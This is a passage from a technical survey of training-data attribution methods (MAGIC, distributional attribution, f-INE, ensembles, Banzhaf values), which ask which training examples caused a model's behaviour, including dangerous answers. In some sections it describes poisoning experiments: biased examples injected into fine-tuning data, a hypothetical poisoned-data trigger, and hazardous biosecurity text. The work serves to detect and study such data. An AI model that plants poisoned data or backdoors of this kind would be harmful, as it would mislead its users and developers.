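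## Can one model be explained exactly by fixing the randomness?

One model can be explained almost exactly if its developer planned for it. When the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice stay the same, the MAGIC method can predict very accurately how removing a small random part of the training data would have changed the model. But MAGIC's scores hold only for that one run, and they failed in a test on a full pretraining run.

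### Explaining a model and explaining a recipe

Suppose a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice, and an investigator wants to know which training documents made it do so. A list of the documents that matter on average across a thousand reruns of training could be wrong about this chatbot. From this point of view, disagreement between reruns doesn't matter much, because the investigator only needs to explain the chatbot that was deployed.

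When Ilyas and Engstrom introduced MAGIC, they argued that earlier methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, which may not be how an existing model would have behaved with different training data. Single-model attribution holds all randomness fixed, which removes the variance between seeds and makes a perfect prediction possible in principle. Gunn (2026) adopts the same definition in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* and considers it more useful and harder to satisfy. The idea is older than MAGIC. Deng and colleagues trace it to Hara and others, who asked in 2019 how a run would have ended if one example had been missing from one step.

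In their position paper on training dynamics, Biderman and colleagues write that the two kinds of attribution answer different questions and that researchers often confuse them. Retraining on reshuffled data explains a training recipe, while holding the run fixed explains a particular model. They add that averaging over seeds is a choice to treat the differences between seeds as noise. That makes sense for a developer choosing data for the next model, but someone investigating an existing model may need the details that averaging removes.

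Fixing the seed doesn't remove the role of luck, though. One of the test images in Jordan's experiment was classified correctly in 36% of training runs. For a run that got it wrong, single-model attribution could correctly identify training images whose removal would have fixed the error. But retraining on the same data with a new seed would also have had a 36% chance of fixing it. The attribution scores measure the data's effect given the original seed, but not the effect of the seed itself.

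### How MAGIC computes the scores

MAGIC gives each training example $i$ a data weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss. A data weight of 1 means normal training. A data weight of 0 removes the example but leaves its place in the batch empty, so nothing else moves. Training is then a chain of updates with no randomness in it:

$$s_{t+1} = h_t\Big(s_t,\ \sum_{i \in B_t} w_i \nabla \ell(z_i; s_t)\Big)$$

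Here $s_t$ is the training state at step $t$, which includes the model's weights and any running averages the optimizer keeps. $B_t$ is the batch, $\ell$ is the loss, and $h_t$ is the update rule.

Let $f(w)$ be the behavior of the final model, such as its loss on one test case. Its gradient with respect to the data weights $w$ measures how the behavior would change if each example counted slightly more. This is the same influence function as before, but MAGIC calculates it through the actual training steps instead of estimating it from the curvature of the loss at the end of training.

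The calculation runs backward. It starts with $\Delta_T$, the sensitivity of the behavior to small changes in the final state. Then, for each step from the last to the first, it computes

$$b_t = \nabla_w \big(h_t^{\top} \Delta_{t+1}\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_t = \nabla_{s_t} \big(h_t^{\top} \Delta_{t+1}\big)$$

The vector $b_t$ holds the effect that each data weight has through step $t$, and $\Delta_t$ is the sensitivity of the behavior to the state before that step. Adding up $b_t$ over all steps gives each example's score, $\tau_i$. The prediction for a model trained without a set of examples $R$ is

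$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) - \sum_{i \in R} \tau_i$$

where $f(\mathbf{1})$ is the behavior of the original model.

The earlier one-weight model goes from 0 to 0.5 on example A and then to 0.25 on example B. Suppose the behavior is the final weight. B's step changed the weight by −0.25, so B's score is −0.25. That step also halved the weight it started from, so the sensitivity to the earlier state is 0.5. A's step changed the weight by 0.5, so A's score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Subtracting each score from the final weight gives predictions of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 without A and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 without B, and both are correct.

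Going backward requires the state at every step, and a large model's states take up too much space to save all of them. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and recovers the others by repeating the steps in between. REPLAY divides the run into segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then returns to the last segment, divides it in the same way, and continues until it has a short stretch of consecutive states to work through. With ten segments at each level, a run of 1,000 steps needs about 30 saved states and about four training runs' worth of steps. The repeated steps have to reproduce the original states, so this works only if training is deterministic.

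### Why training has to be smooth

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in an example's data weight, but removing the example lowers that weight from 1 to 0. The gradient predicts the effect of removal well only if the effect grows roughly in proportion to the change, so that lowering the weight by 0.2 does about twice as much as lowering it by 0.1. Training is smooth in this sense when a small change in the data weights changes the gradient only a little.

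Standard training often isn't smooth. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradients taken through it were often infinite and generally not useful. One cause in Adam and AdamW is a square root whose slope becomes infinite as the number under it approaches zero. Adding a small constant under the root prevents this. For ResNet-9, the researchers made training smoother by widening the network, rescaling its internal signals before each activation function instead of after it, and shrinking its outputs. The smoothest versions were almost as accurate as the best ones. Ilyas and Engstrom also suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of all data used in those steps.

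Smoothness probably explains how MAGIC can work even though training can be unstable. In the CIFAR-10 network that Summers and Dinneen studied, changing one initial weight by a single bit changed about 10% of the predictions. If every run were that sensitive, no simple formula could predict the effect of removing data. But a developer has to choose a smooth recipe before training. Retraining an existing model with a smoother recipe would produce a different model, and MAGIC would explain that one instead.

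### How well the predictions match retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of training examples, retrained with everything else fixed, and compared the results with MAGIC's predictions. When they removed 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score (LDS) for ResNet-9 was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC reached 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the actual loss values, whereas the earlier methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude.

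Others have since obtained similar results. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an open-source attribution library, tested MAGIC on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, using 400 retrained models. MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.983, while the best of three methods that need less compute reached 0.387. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports an LDS of 0.91 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 for a small language model fine-tuned on children's stories.

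The comparison with earlier methods is a little unfair, because some of them, such as TRAK, average over several models to predict the average run. But *MathaMAGICal* found a large gap between MAGIC and the gradient dot product even on the same model. Over short stretches of training, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.57 to 0.99, while the gradient dot product at the starting checkpoint reached only −0.08 to 0.21.

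MAGIC becomes less accurate as more training data is removed, because the effects of removing individual examples no longer sum to the effect of removing them together. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that the LDS dropped from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the images instead of 1%. It didn't drop for the language model, perhaps because they fine-tuned it for only 256 steps at a very low learning rate.

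### What it costs to explain many predictions

Explaining one prediction with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10, that made it 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK and a standard approximation of influence functions. However, MAGIC needs another replay for each further test case, while the other methods need little extra computation. Explaining 500 predictions separately would take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

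Chen and colleagues reduce this computation by replaying combinations of test cases. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one replay can score any weighted combination. Explaining a model's average behavior over 500 prompts therefore takes only one replay. Explaining each prompt separately is harder, so the researchers replay a limited number of combinations and estimate each prompt's scores using the mixture of results that matches them most closely. Finding that mixture takes an additional forward pass through training for each replay.

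They offer two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE is designed to reproduce the scores themselves, so it concentrates on the test cases with the largest scores. SPELL treats all test cases more equally and predicts the results of retraining better on average. The table shows SPELL's LDS for 500 test cases, with exact MAGIC in the last row.

| Replays | CIFAR-10, 1% removed | CIFAR-10, 5% removed | Children's stories, 1% removed |
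|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 500 (exact) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.995 |

Using a tenth of the replays thus reduced accuracy by more than 60%, and using a fifth reduced it by about half. Accuracy also varied widely around the average from one test case to another. With 500 replays for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, MAGE reached 0.92 for the quarter of images with the largest scores, as good as exact MAGIC, but only 0.35 for the quarter with the smallest. SPELL reached 0.76 and 0.59 for the same two groups. Anyone investigating one dangerous answer would do better to run an exact replay of that answer.

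### Exact scores still differ between runs

In the one-weight model, A's effect depended on whether it came before or after B, so a score that is exact for one run can be wrong for another.

*MathaMAGICal* found the same problem in models learning arithmetic. It scored blocks of 512 tokens and compared the rankings from different runs. Between seeds, the rank correlation was 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Keeping the same blocks but changing the batch size, optimizer or damping constant gave correlations of −0.01 to 0.09. Most of the short-window scores had predicted the results of retraining well within their own runs, so the disagreement arose mainly because the blocks had different effects in different runs, and errors in the estimates can't explain much of it.

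The kinds of text with large effects were more consistent across runs. Half of the training data was web text, and the rest was arithmetic in four formats. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their expected share of both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks. A developer could learn from this that the model is sensitive to worked examples, but not which ones will matter in the next run or whether a given one will help or hurt.

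### Missing records and long runs

MAGIC needs the original data order, the initial state and software that repeats every step, including rounding. Few outsiders have all of this. Quirke and colleagues note that open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen come with only their final weights, so outside researchers can use MAGIC only on fine-tuning they do themselves.

Long runs are a problem even with complete records. Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 run had 600 steps, and those of Chen and colleagues had 2,000. *MathaMAGICal* tried MAGIC on a pretraining run of 30,518 steps. The sensitivity $\Delta_t$ grew by 0.4 to 0.5% with every step backward, which multiplies it by more than $10^{50}$ over the run. Standard 32-bit numbers reach only about $10^{38}$, and nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the sensitivity kept the scores finite, but the resulting full-run scores, described earlier,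 did no better than chance. Raising the damping constant didn't solve the problem either, because the model then failed to learn arithmetic.

Short windows worked much better, including in a larger, 152-million-parameter model, where each of four 100-step windows had a median LDS between 0.86 and 0.99. But each window was a separate continuation from a saved checkpoint, using new data, and its scores explained the model at the end of the window. They don't measure how that stage of training affected the finished model, because thousands of later steps could have strengthened or undone the effects.

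### Removing a chosen set of examples

Most of these tests removed random examples, but an investigator usually wants to know about a particular set, such as everything from one website. Suppose 100 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images are near copies of each other. A random 1% of the data contains about one of them and almost never more than a few. A high LDS is therefore good evidence about the effects of individual images, especially those with large effects, but little evidence of what would happen if all 100 were removed.

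The earlier example with two identical copies of A shows how wrong the prediction can be. Both copies pull the single weight toward 1, and the final loss is 0.06. Each copy's exact score is −0.125, so MAGIC predicts that removing both will raise the loss by 0.25. The actual increase is 0.94, nearly four times the prediction.

Gunn makes this objection to all methods that add up individual effects. The sum may be accurate for random deletions but poor for many closely related examples, and more computation doesn't help. Gunn's alternative also uses higher-order derivatives, which capture how the effect of one removal depends on another. For the two copies, second-order terms raise the predicted increase from 0.25 to 0.63, and including terms up to fourth order makes it exact. The method does its heavy computation during training, and nobody has to specify in advance which behavior they will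 ask about. However, halving the error takes roughly four times as much computation and storage. The guarantee also assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly, which Gunn has checked only in small experiments with a tiny language model.

*MathaMAGICal* removed all the worked examples and continued training from the same checkpoint. The model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after random removal, even though the positive and negative scores of the worked examples nearly cancelled out, which might suggest a small effect. This isn't a strict test of MAGIC, because the scores covered 100 steps and the removal experiment made eight passes through the data. But it shows that the scores of individual blocks may reveal little about a whole category.

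Quirke and colleagues had more success with a targeted removal. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered hazardous knowledge out of its training data, and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from a collection of hazardous texts. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. The top-ranked tokens mattered as a group, but the experiment didn't show whether MAGIC had predicted the size of the effect.

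### Going from one model to the recipe

Exact scores can also help explain a recipe. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging a perfect single-model method's predictions over many seeds gives a perfect prediction of the average run. But the average can't be used to predict individual runs. Suppose a document raises the rate of dangerous answers by 2 percentage points in half of all runs and lowers it by 2 points in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so an investigator can't learn from the average what the document did to the deployed model.

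Averaging may also take many runs. The highest correlation between seeds in *MathaMAGICal* was 0.08. If we treat this as the reliability of a single run, then by the formula for averaged scores, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 46 seeds. At three to five training runs per replay, explaining one behavior would take as much compute as 138 to 230 training runs. If the true correlation is zero, no number of seeds would be enough, because individual blocks would have no consistent effect.

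## Can influence be measured over all the runs that could have happened?

Influence can be measured over all the runs that could have happened, but a reliable answer usually takes dozens to thousands of training runs. The methods that use the least compute avoid this by treating the steps of one run, or random variations of one model, as if they were separate runs. That can make the scores look more certain than they are, because a single run contains no evidence of how training with another seed would have turned out.

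### Influence as a change in a distribution

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each run as a random draw and compare two distributions of a measured behavior: one for models trained on all the data, and one for models trained without a certain example. If $X$ and $Y$ are random draws from the first and second distributions, three possible measures of influence are

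$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Y]}_{\text{mean influence}}\qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(X)}_{\text{variance influence}}\qquad \underbrace{W_2(X,Y)}_{\text{Wasserstein influence}}$$

Mean influence is the change in the average result across runs when a training example is removed. Variance influence is positive if removing the example makes reruns differ more from each other. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures how far the whole distribution of results moves. For equal numbers of runs with and without the example, its estimate is the root mean square difference between the two sets of results, paired in order from lowest to highest.

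Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 4% of test prompts in half of all runs and to 6% in the other half. The table shows what might happen if a developer removed one of three documents, and gives each document's mean and Wasserstein influence in percentage points.

| Removed document | Dangerous answers after removal | Mean | Variance | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% in half of runs, 7% in the other half | −1 | 0 | 1 |
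| B | 2% in half of runs, 8% in the other half | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| C | Runs that had 4% now have 6%, and the reverse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An average over runs would miss document B, even though half of the models trained without it give dangerous answers to 8% of prompts. Only single-model attribution would detect document C. Removing it changes every run by 2 points but leaves the distribution over runs the same, so all three measures miss it.

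Mlodozeniec and colleagues give an example in which a network fits a curve to a small set of points. Removing point 30 changed the average prediction at a test location the most. Removing point 31 changed the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs, so point 31 had the largest Wasserstein influence.

They also compared the measures on two larger tasks, predicting the strength of concrete and classifying MNIST digits. For each task they removed 20 different random tenths of the data, trained 50 models on the remaining data each time, and ranked the removals by influence under each measure. The mean and Wasserstein rankings shared about half of their top tenth, but the mean and variance rankings shared only 8% of theirs on the concrete task and 11% on MNIST, about what we would expect by chance.

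Noise could explain much of that last result. A variance estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20%, and removing a random tenth of the data may well change the variance by less than that. Ranking the removals by variance again with 50 new seeds would show whether the ranking repeats.

### Following a removal through training

To predict $Y$ without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues differentiate through the training run, as MAGIC does. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the weights at step $t$ change as example $k$ loses weight in the loss, on a scale where 0 is normal training and 1 is full removal. For plain SGD with batches $B_t$ of $b$ examples,

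$$r_{t+1} = \Big(I - \frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{i\in B_t}\nabla^2\ell_i(\theta_t)\Big)\, r_t \;+\; \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\mathbf{1}[k\in B_t]\,\nabla\ell_k(\theta_t)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The first term carries the earlier effect forward and shrinks it in directions where the loss curves upward. The second term adds the effect of leaving out example $k$ if it is in the current batch. The predicted final weights without example $k$ are $\theta_T + r_T$.

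In the earlier one-weight model with A first, $r$ for A is −0.5 after the first step and −0.25 after the second. The predicted final weight without A is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, which is correct.

MAGIC computes the same derivatives backward, which scores every training example for one behavior. Computing them forward predicts the effect of one example or group on every behavior. The forward method doesn't need to save or recompute earlier states, but it needs a separate $r_t$, as large as the model, for each example or group.

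Repeating this with many seeds gives a sample of $X$ and a matching predicted sample of $Y$. Any of the three measures can then be computed from the same runs.

### Influence functions without a convex loss

Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that if training goes on long enough, the recursion leads to the influence-function formula even when the loss isn't convex:

$$r_T \;\to\; \tfrac{1}{N}\,H^{+}\,\nabla\ell_k(\theta^*) \;+\; \text{a part along flat directions}$$

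Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $\theta^*$ is the point where the run ends, and $H^{+}$ inverts the Hessian only in directions where the loss is curved. Influence functions leave out the remaining part, which lies along directions where the training loss is perfectly flat. This part depends on the path the run took, but it hardly affected the measured behavior in the tests.

The proof still needs several conditions:

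- The gradients and curvature of the loss are bounded and change smoothly.
- The step sizes shrink toward zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite.
- The weights and $r_t$ stay bounded.
- The removed example's gradient has no component along the flat directions, and the curvature in all other directions stays clear of zero.
- Near the minima, training converges quickly enough.
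- The run ends at a local minimum. If it ends at a saddle point, $r_t$ should grow without limit.

Developers usually stop training large language models well before reaching a minimum and rarely use plain SGD, so the theorem doesn't cover those models. On the concrete task, the correlation between the recursion's predictions and those of influence functions rose to about 90% late in training.

Both methods can still be wrong. If the one-weight model trains on A and B over and over with shrinking steps, it settles at 0.5. Both methods predict that it would settle at 0.25 without A, but it would settle at 0. They are wrong because they assume a small change, and A is half of the data.

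Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive the influence formula a second way, by treating the final weights as a random draw that favors low loss. This derivation assumes that the removed example has the same loss at every global minimum of the training loss. This excludes the important case where removing an example makes training favor one minimum over another.

On the concrete task, the correlation between the predicted and actual average results of leave-one-out retraining was close to zero with few seeds and approached 90% with hundreds. The seeds for the full and reduced datasets were independent, so the method didn't need to match individual runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out retraining is noisy rather than broken, though they tested this on only one small network.

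Changes in variance were harder to predict, and for random groups of examples, every method except the full recursion did poorly. On MNIST, though, influence functions found examples whose removal made reruns more alike, and retraining confirmed this effect. Influence functions may be able to find extreme cases even if they can't rank ordinary ones.

### Influence as a hypothesis test

*f-INE* defines the influence of a set of training examples $S$ by how easily a tester could tell models trained with $S$ from models trained without it. The tester measures one trained model and guesses whether its training data included $S$. The probability of a false alarm, where the tester concludes that $S$ was missing when it was included, is $\alpha$, and the probability of missing a real removal is $\beta$.

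A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but misses more removals. The trade-off curve gives the lowest possible $\beta$ for each $\alpha$. If $S$ has no influence, the tester can only guess, and $\beta = 1-\alpha$. The more influence $S$ has, the further the curve drops below that line.

A whole curve for every training example would be unwieldy, so the method reduces it to one number. Suppose the measured behavior follows a normal distribution whose mean shifts by $\mu$ standard deviations when $S$ is gone. Then

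$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

for every $\alpha$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 5% false alarms, the tester would detect about 7% of removals at $\mu = 0.2$, 26% at $\mu = 1$ and 91% at $\mu = 3$. In this simple case $\mu$ equals $d/s$, the effect divided by the standard deviation between runs, so the earlier sample-size formula becomes $15.7/\mu^2$ runs per arm.

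The mean effect over runs isn't always enough to decide which training example to remove. *f-INE* compares two harmful examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the second raises it by 1 point, but only in one run out of ten, so the mean effect is also 0.1 points. A developer who will retrain only once should remove the first, because removing the second will probably make no difference, but one who will train many models and keep the best should remove the second.

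Which example is more influential depends on the test's false-alarm rate, because their trade-off curves cross. If the seed alone gives accuracy a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects removal of the first example 7% of the time and of the second 11% of the time. At a 50% false-alarm rate, a test detects removal of the first 58% of the time and of the second 55%.

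The paper argues that such conflicts disappear in practice because training consists of many small steps. The combined curve of many small influences approaches the normal one, by a result similar to the central limit theorem. If each of $k$ steps has an influence of $\mu$, their total influence is at most $\mu\sqrt{k}$.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on influence, because it describes a tester who sees every training step, while someone studying a finished model sees only the end result. An example whose effect later training erased could be easy to detect along the way but have no influence on the final model. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't prove that the finished models' curve has the normal shape. A single $\mu$ describes an effect badly if the effect appears in only one run out of ten.

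### Can steps within one run stand in for separate runs?

Measuring $\mu$ directly would take hundreds of runs with and without $S$. The f-INE algorithm instead collects its samples during training. After each pass through the data, it draws two random batches, adds $S$ to one, and computes how closely each batch's gradients align with the gradient of the test case. After $T$ passes, it has $T$ values with $S$ and $T$ without. It also trains a second model and subtracts that model's values to reduce the correlation between neighboring steps. Finally, it tries every threshold for separating the two sets and keeps the $\mu$ furthest from zero.

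Both models train on all of the data, including $S$, so the algorithm never uses a model trained without $S$. It measures whether $S$ makes a batch's gradients stand out, which is closer to what TracIn does than to retraining.

The steps of one run also share its initial weights and its history. Suppose each measured value is the true effect plus a deviation specific to the run, with variance $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$, and independent noise at each step, with variance $\sigma_{\text{step}}^2$. The average over $T$ steps of one run then has variance

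$$\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{step}}^2}{T}$$

If the variance between runs and the variance between steps within a run are both 1, averaging 100 steps of one run gives a variance of 1.01, while averaging one step from each of 100 runs gives 0.02. Taking more steps from one run doesn't reduce the variance between runs or make it possible to estimate. *f-INE* acknowledges that the steps are not strictly independent, but weaker correlation between neighboring steps wouldn't solve this problem.

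Keeping the most extreme $\mu$ biases the estimate away from zero. If one of 100 values with $S$ and five of 100 without it lie above some threshold, $\mu$ is about 0.7, although a difference that small could easily be chance. Steps can therefore replace runs for finding examples whose gradients stand out throughout training, but not for measuring how much those examples' influence would vary with another seed.

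f-INE still did well in a practical test. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with answers, after adding 50 examples biased against Joe Biden and 50 biased against abortion. Negative answers increased by 40% for Biden and 60% for abortion, although each topic had only ten test questions. Over three training runs, f-INE placed on average more than 60% of the Biden examples in the top 20% of its ranking. LESS placed 44% there, and a random ranking would place 20%. An investigator would still have to check many harmless examples, because the top 20% contains about 220.

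One biased example was a gentle story about Biden's childhood that ended with a doubt about his sincerity. LESS, which averages gradient similarity over checkpoints, scored it only 0.04. The story's similarity to the test case was unusual at only some checkpoints, but f-INE uses the whole distribution and ranked it in the top 10%.

Across these three separate training runs, f-INE's coefficient of variation was 64% lower than LESS's, so the figure does reflect the effect of the seed. But the coefficient exaggerates the variation of scores near zero. Many LESS scores may be near zero, while f-INE's choice of threshold pushes its scores away from zero. The comparison could therefore favor f-INE even if its rankings were no more repeatable than LESS's.

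### Cheaper ensembles

The simplest way to account for the seed is to train $I$ models, score the data with each, and average the scores, as Karthikeyan and Søgaard did. TRAK averages two parts of its formula separately and then multiplies them:

$$\text{TRAK}(z_i,z)=\Big(\frac{1}{I}\sum_{m=1}^{I}\big(1-p_i^{(m)}\big)\Big)\Big(\frac{1}{I}\sum_{m=1}^{I}\phi_m(z)^{\top}(\Phi_m^{\top}\Phi_m)^{-1}\phi_m(z_i)\Big)$$

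If both parts are unusually large in the same model, those two values then can't be multiplied together.

In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to train fewer models. Their dropout ensemble switches off random parts of each trained network, scores the data, and repeats this with other random parts. Their LoRA ensemble adds small sets of trainable weights, called adapters, to a trained model. It fine-tunes several adapters on random halves of the data and scores the data with each adapter.

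On small image classifiers, TRAK predicted the results of retraining better with five dropout models than with 25 ordinary ones. For a transformer that generates piano music, one model with dropout did better than ten ordinary ones. One music model with three adapters matched five ordinary models and took 78% less training time. Dropout also improved influence functions and the two gradient comparisons, but Deng and colleagues tested those methods only on MNIST because the methods worked poorly on harder tasks.

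These improvements are in accuracy, measured by the LDS. The study didn't check whether two seeds would give the same list. All dropout variants of one model share that run's deviation, as do the steps of a single run. The results suggest that much of what ordinary ensembles fix is noise in the scoring of each model, which averaging over dropout can also remove.

### Averaging over a thousand models

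Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, used real training runs throughout. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, 1,000 times on random parts of a set of 1,500 questions and answers. Each record had a 50% chance of being in any given run. The influence of record $i$ on record $t$ is

$$I(i\to t) = \big(\text{mean loss on } t \text{ in runs without } i\big) - \big(\text{mean loss on } t \text{ in runs with } i\big)$$

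About 500 of the 1,000 runs include each record and about 500 leave it out, so the same runs provide all 2.25 million influence values. The averages cover both the seed and the choice of the other training data.

Meeus and colleagues tested how many models this takes by dividing the 1,000 runs into equal-sized groups, computing each record's influence on itself within each group, and comparing the rankings. The rank correlation between groups quickly approached 1 as the groups grew. With 500 models per group, a record's score differed negligibly between groups. They report these results as curves, without giving values for the correlations.

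This is good evidence for self-influence, which is usually the largest influence on a record. The influence of one record on another is much harder to measure. If the loss has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs and the true influences have a variance of $V$, the expected correlation between two separate groups of $M$ models is

$$\frac{V}{V + 4s^2/M}$$

If $s$ is 0.5 and the true influences have a standard deviation of 0.5, groups of 20 models agree at 0.83 and groups of 1,000 at 0.996. With the same $s$ but a standard deviation of 0.02, even groups of 1,000 agree at only 0.29. The study also made agreement easier by combining two sets of records with very different self-influence.

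For one of those groups, Meeus and colleagues took 100 records and added four near copies of each, with one word or word fragment of the answer replaced. These 100 records had an average self-influence of 0.50, compared with 1.41 for records without near copies. Yet the fine-tuned model reproduced the answers of the records with near copies much more closely. Its average overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.36 for those records and 0.07 for the others.

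Averaging over more runs doesn't fix this redundancy, because a run that leaves out one of the five versions has a 15 in 16 chance of including at least one of the others.

The full set of influences reveals near copies. For a record without near copies, the largest influence was on average nine times the second largest, while for a record with near copies it was only 1.3 times as large. The same check worked on real images. After training 1,000 classifiers on random parts of a 20,000-image subset of CIFAR-10, the researchers found an image whose self-influence (0.6680) was almost equal to another image's influence on it (0.6681). The two images looked almost the same.

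### Scores designed to withstand noise

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, asked which way of scoring training data is hardest for noise to upset. Their answer comes from the study of voting power. Lionel Penrose introduced the idea in 1946, and John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1964. If $U(S)$ is the performance of a model trained on the subset $S$ of $n$ examples, the Banzhaf value of example $i$ is

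$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \big[\,U(S\cup\{i\}) - U(S)\,\big]$$

The Banzhaf value of example $i$ is the average effect of adding it to each subset of the other examples, with every subset weighted equally. Leave-one-out influence uses only the largest subset, which contains all the other examples. The Shapley value, a better-known score from game theory, gives each subset size the same total weight. Because there are few very small or very large subsets, each of them counts for much more than a medium-sized one.

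Nobody can train on all $2^n$ subsets, so Wang and Jia estimate the Banzhaf value by training on random subsets that include each example with probability one half, then subtracting the average performance without example $i$ from the average with it. The influence that Meeus and colleagues measure is therefore a Banzhaf value in which performance means low loss on one record. Wang and Jia note that linear datamodels give the same values if they include each example with probability one half and use no regularization.

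The main theorem is about the safety margin, the smallest amount of noise that could reverse the order of two examples. It covers only pairs in which one example is better than the other by at least $\tau$ on average at every subset size. The amount of noise is the square root of the sum of the squared errors over all $2^n$ subsets.

| Score | Safety margin | With 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $\tau$ | $\tau$ |
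| Shapley value | less than $\tau(n-1)$ | $5.8\,\tau$ |
| Banzhaf value | $\tau\,2^{n/2-1}$ | $16\,\tau$ |

No score in the family that includes these three has a larger margin than the Banzhaf value. Noise does the most damage when it affects the subsets with the most weight. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, so noise in one subset does no more damage than the same noise in another.

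The exponential margin gives less protection than its size suggests, because the total noise also grows exponentially. If the typical error for one subset is $s$, the total is $s\,2^{n/2}$, so the guarantee holds only when $s$ is below $\tau/2$. For single examples in large datasets, $s$ is usually much larger than the example's effect, so in practice the protection comes from averaging over many runs rather than from the theorem.

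Wang and Jia compared five runs on CIFAR-10 that differed only in training randomness. The average rank correlation across the runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value. The runs shared any error from the choice of subsets, so independent estimates would probably agree less.

The Banzhaf value has other weaknesses that the theorem doesn't address:

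- It describes training sets about half the size of the real one. Suppose a hidden trigger works only if the model sees at least 100 poisoned examples, and the data contains 120. A random half contains about 60 and practically never 100, so every poisoned example gets a value near zero.
- It ignores pairs whose order changes with the size of the subset. One example may help more when data is scarce and the other when data is plentiful.
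- Its ranking isn't always the most accurate. Wang and Jia mislabeled 10% of the training data and checked how much of it fell in the lowest-scoring 10%. On CIFAR-10, the Banzhaf value found 22%, compared with 15% for the Shapley value and 9% for leave-one-out. On a fraud detection dataset, the Shapley value did better, with 65% compared with 47%.

### What each method costs in training runs

The table counts the training runs behind the main results. It leaves out the computing time for the scores themselves.

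| Method | Training runs | What they provided |
|---|---|---|
| f-INE | 2 | Scores based on the steps of one run, adjusted with a second |
| LoRA ensemble | 1, plus 3 adapters | About the accuracy of 5 ordinary models |
| Dropout ensemble | 1 to 5 | Better accuracy than 10 to 25 ordinary models |
| Distributional attribution | 50 | Predicted distributions after removing a group of data |
| Distributional attribution | Hundreds per removal | A check on predictions for single examples |
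| Averages over random halves | 1,000 | The influence of 1,500 records on each other |

Checking the predictions for 20 groups of data took another 1,000 runs per task, 50 for each group. Confirming a change in spread takes an especially large number of runs. If the behavior is normally distributed, detecting a 10% change in its standard deviation takes about 780 runs with the data and 780 without it.

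The number of runs needed to estimate Banzhaf values grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size, but it quadruples each time the permitted error halves. A standard worst-case calculation gives about 600,000 runs to estimate all 50,000 values for CIFAR-10 to within one percentage point of accuracy. Fewer runs would be enough for that error, because real accuracy varies much less between runs than the calculation allows for. But a typical image changes accuracy by far less than one point, so the permitted error would have to be much smaller.

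Large numbers of runs are most practical when fine-tuning on a small dataset. Meeus and colleagues trained each of their language models for 45 steps, making three passes over about 750 short records in batches of 50. All 1,000 runs together took about 45,000 steps, only about 1.5 times as many as the single pretraining run on which MAGIC failed.

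## Do reruns agree on which data caused a dangerous behavior?

Reruns of fine-tuning agree fairly well on which examples made a model broadly harmful, as long as they start from the same pretrained model. In the most direct test, influence scores from different seeds had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Agreement was much worse in a reinforcement learning experiment that scored individual responses. Separate pretraining runs on the same data produced models that refused noticeably different requests, although the data accounted for about half of the variation in how often they refused.

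### Bad advice and emergent misalignment

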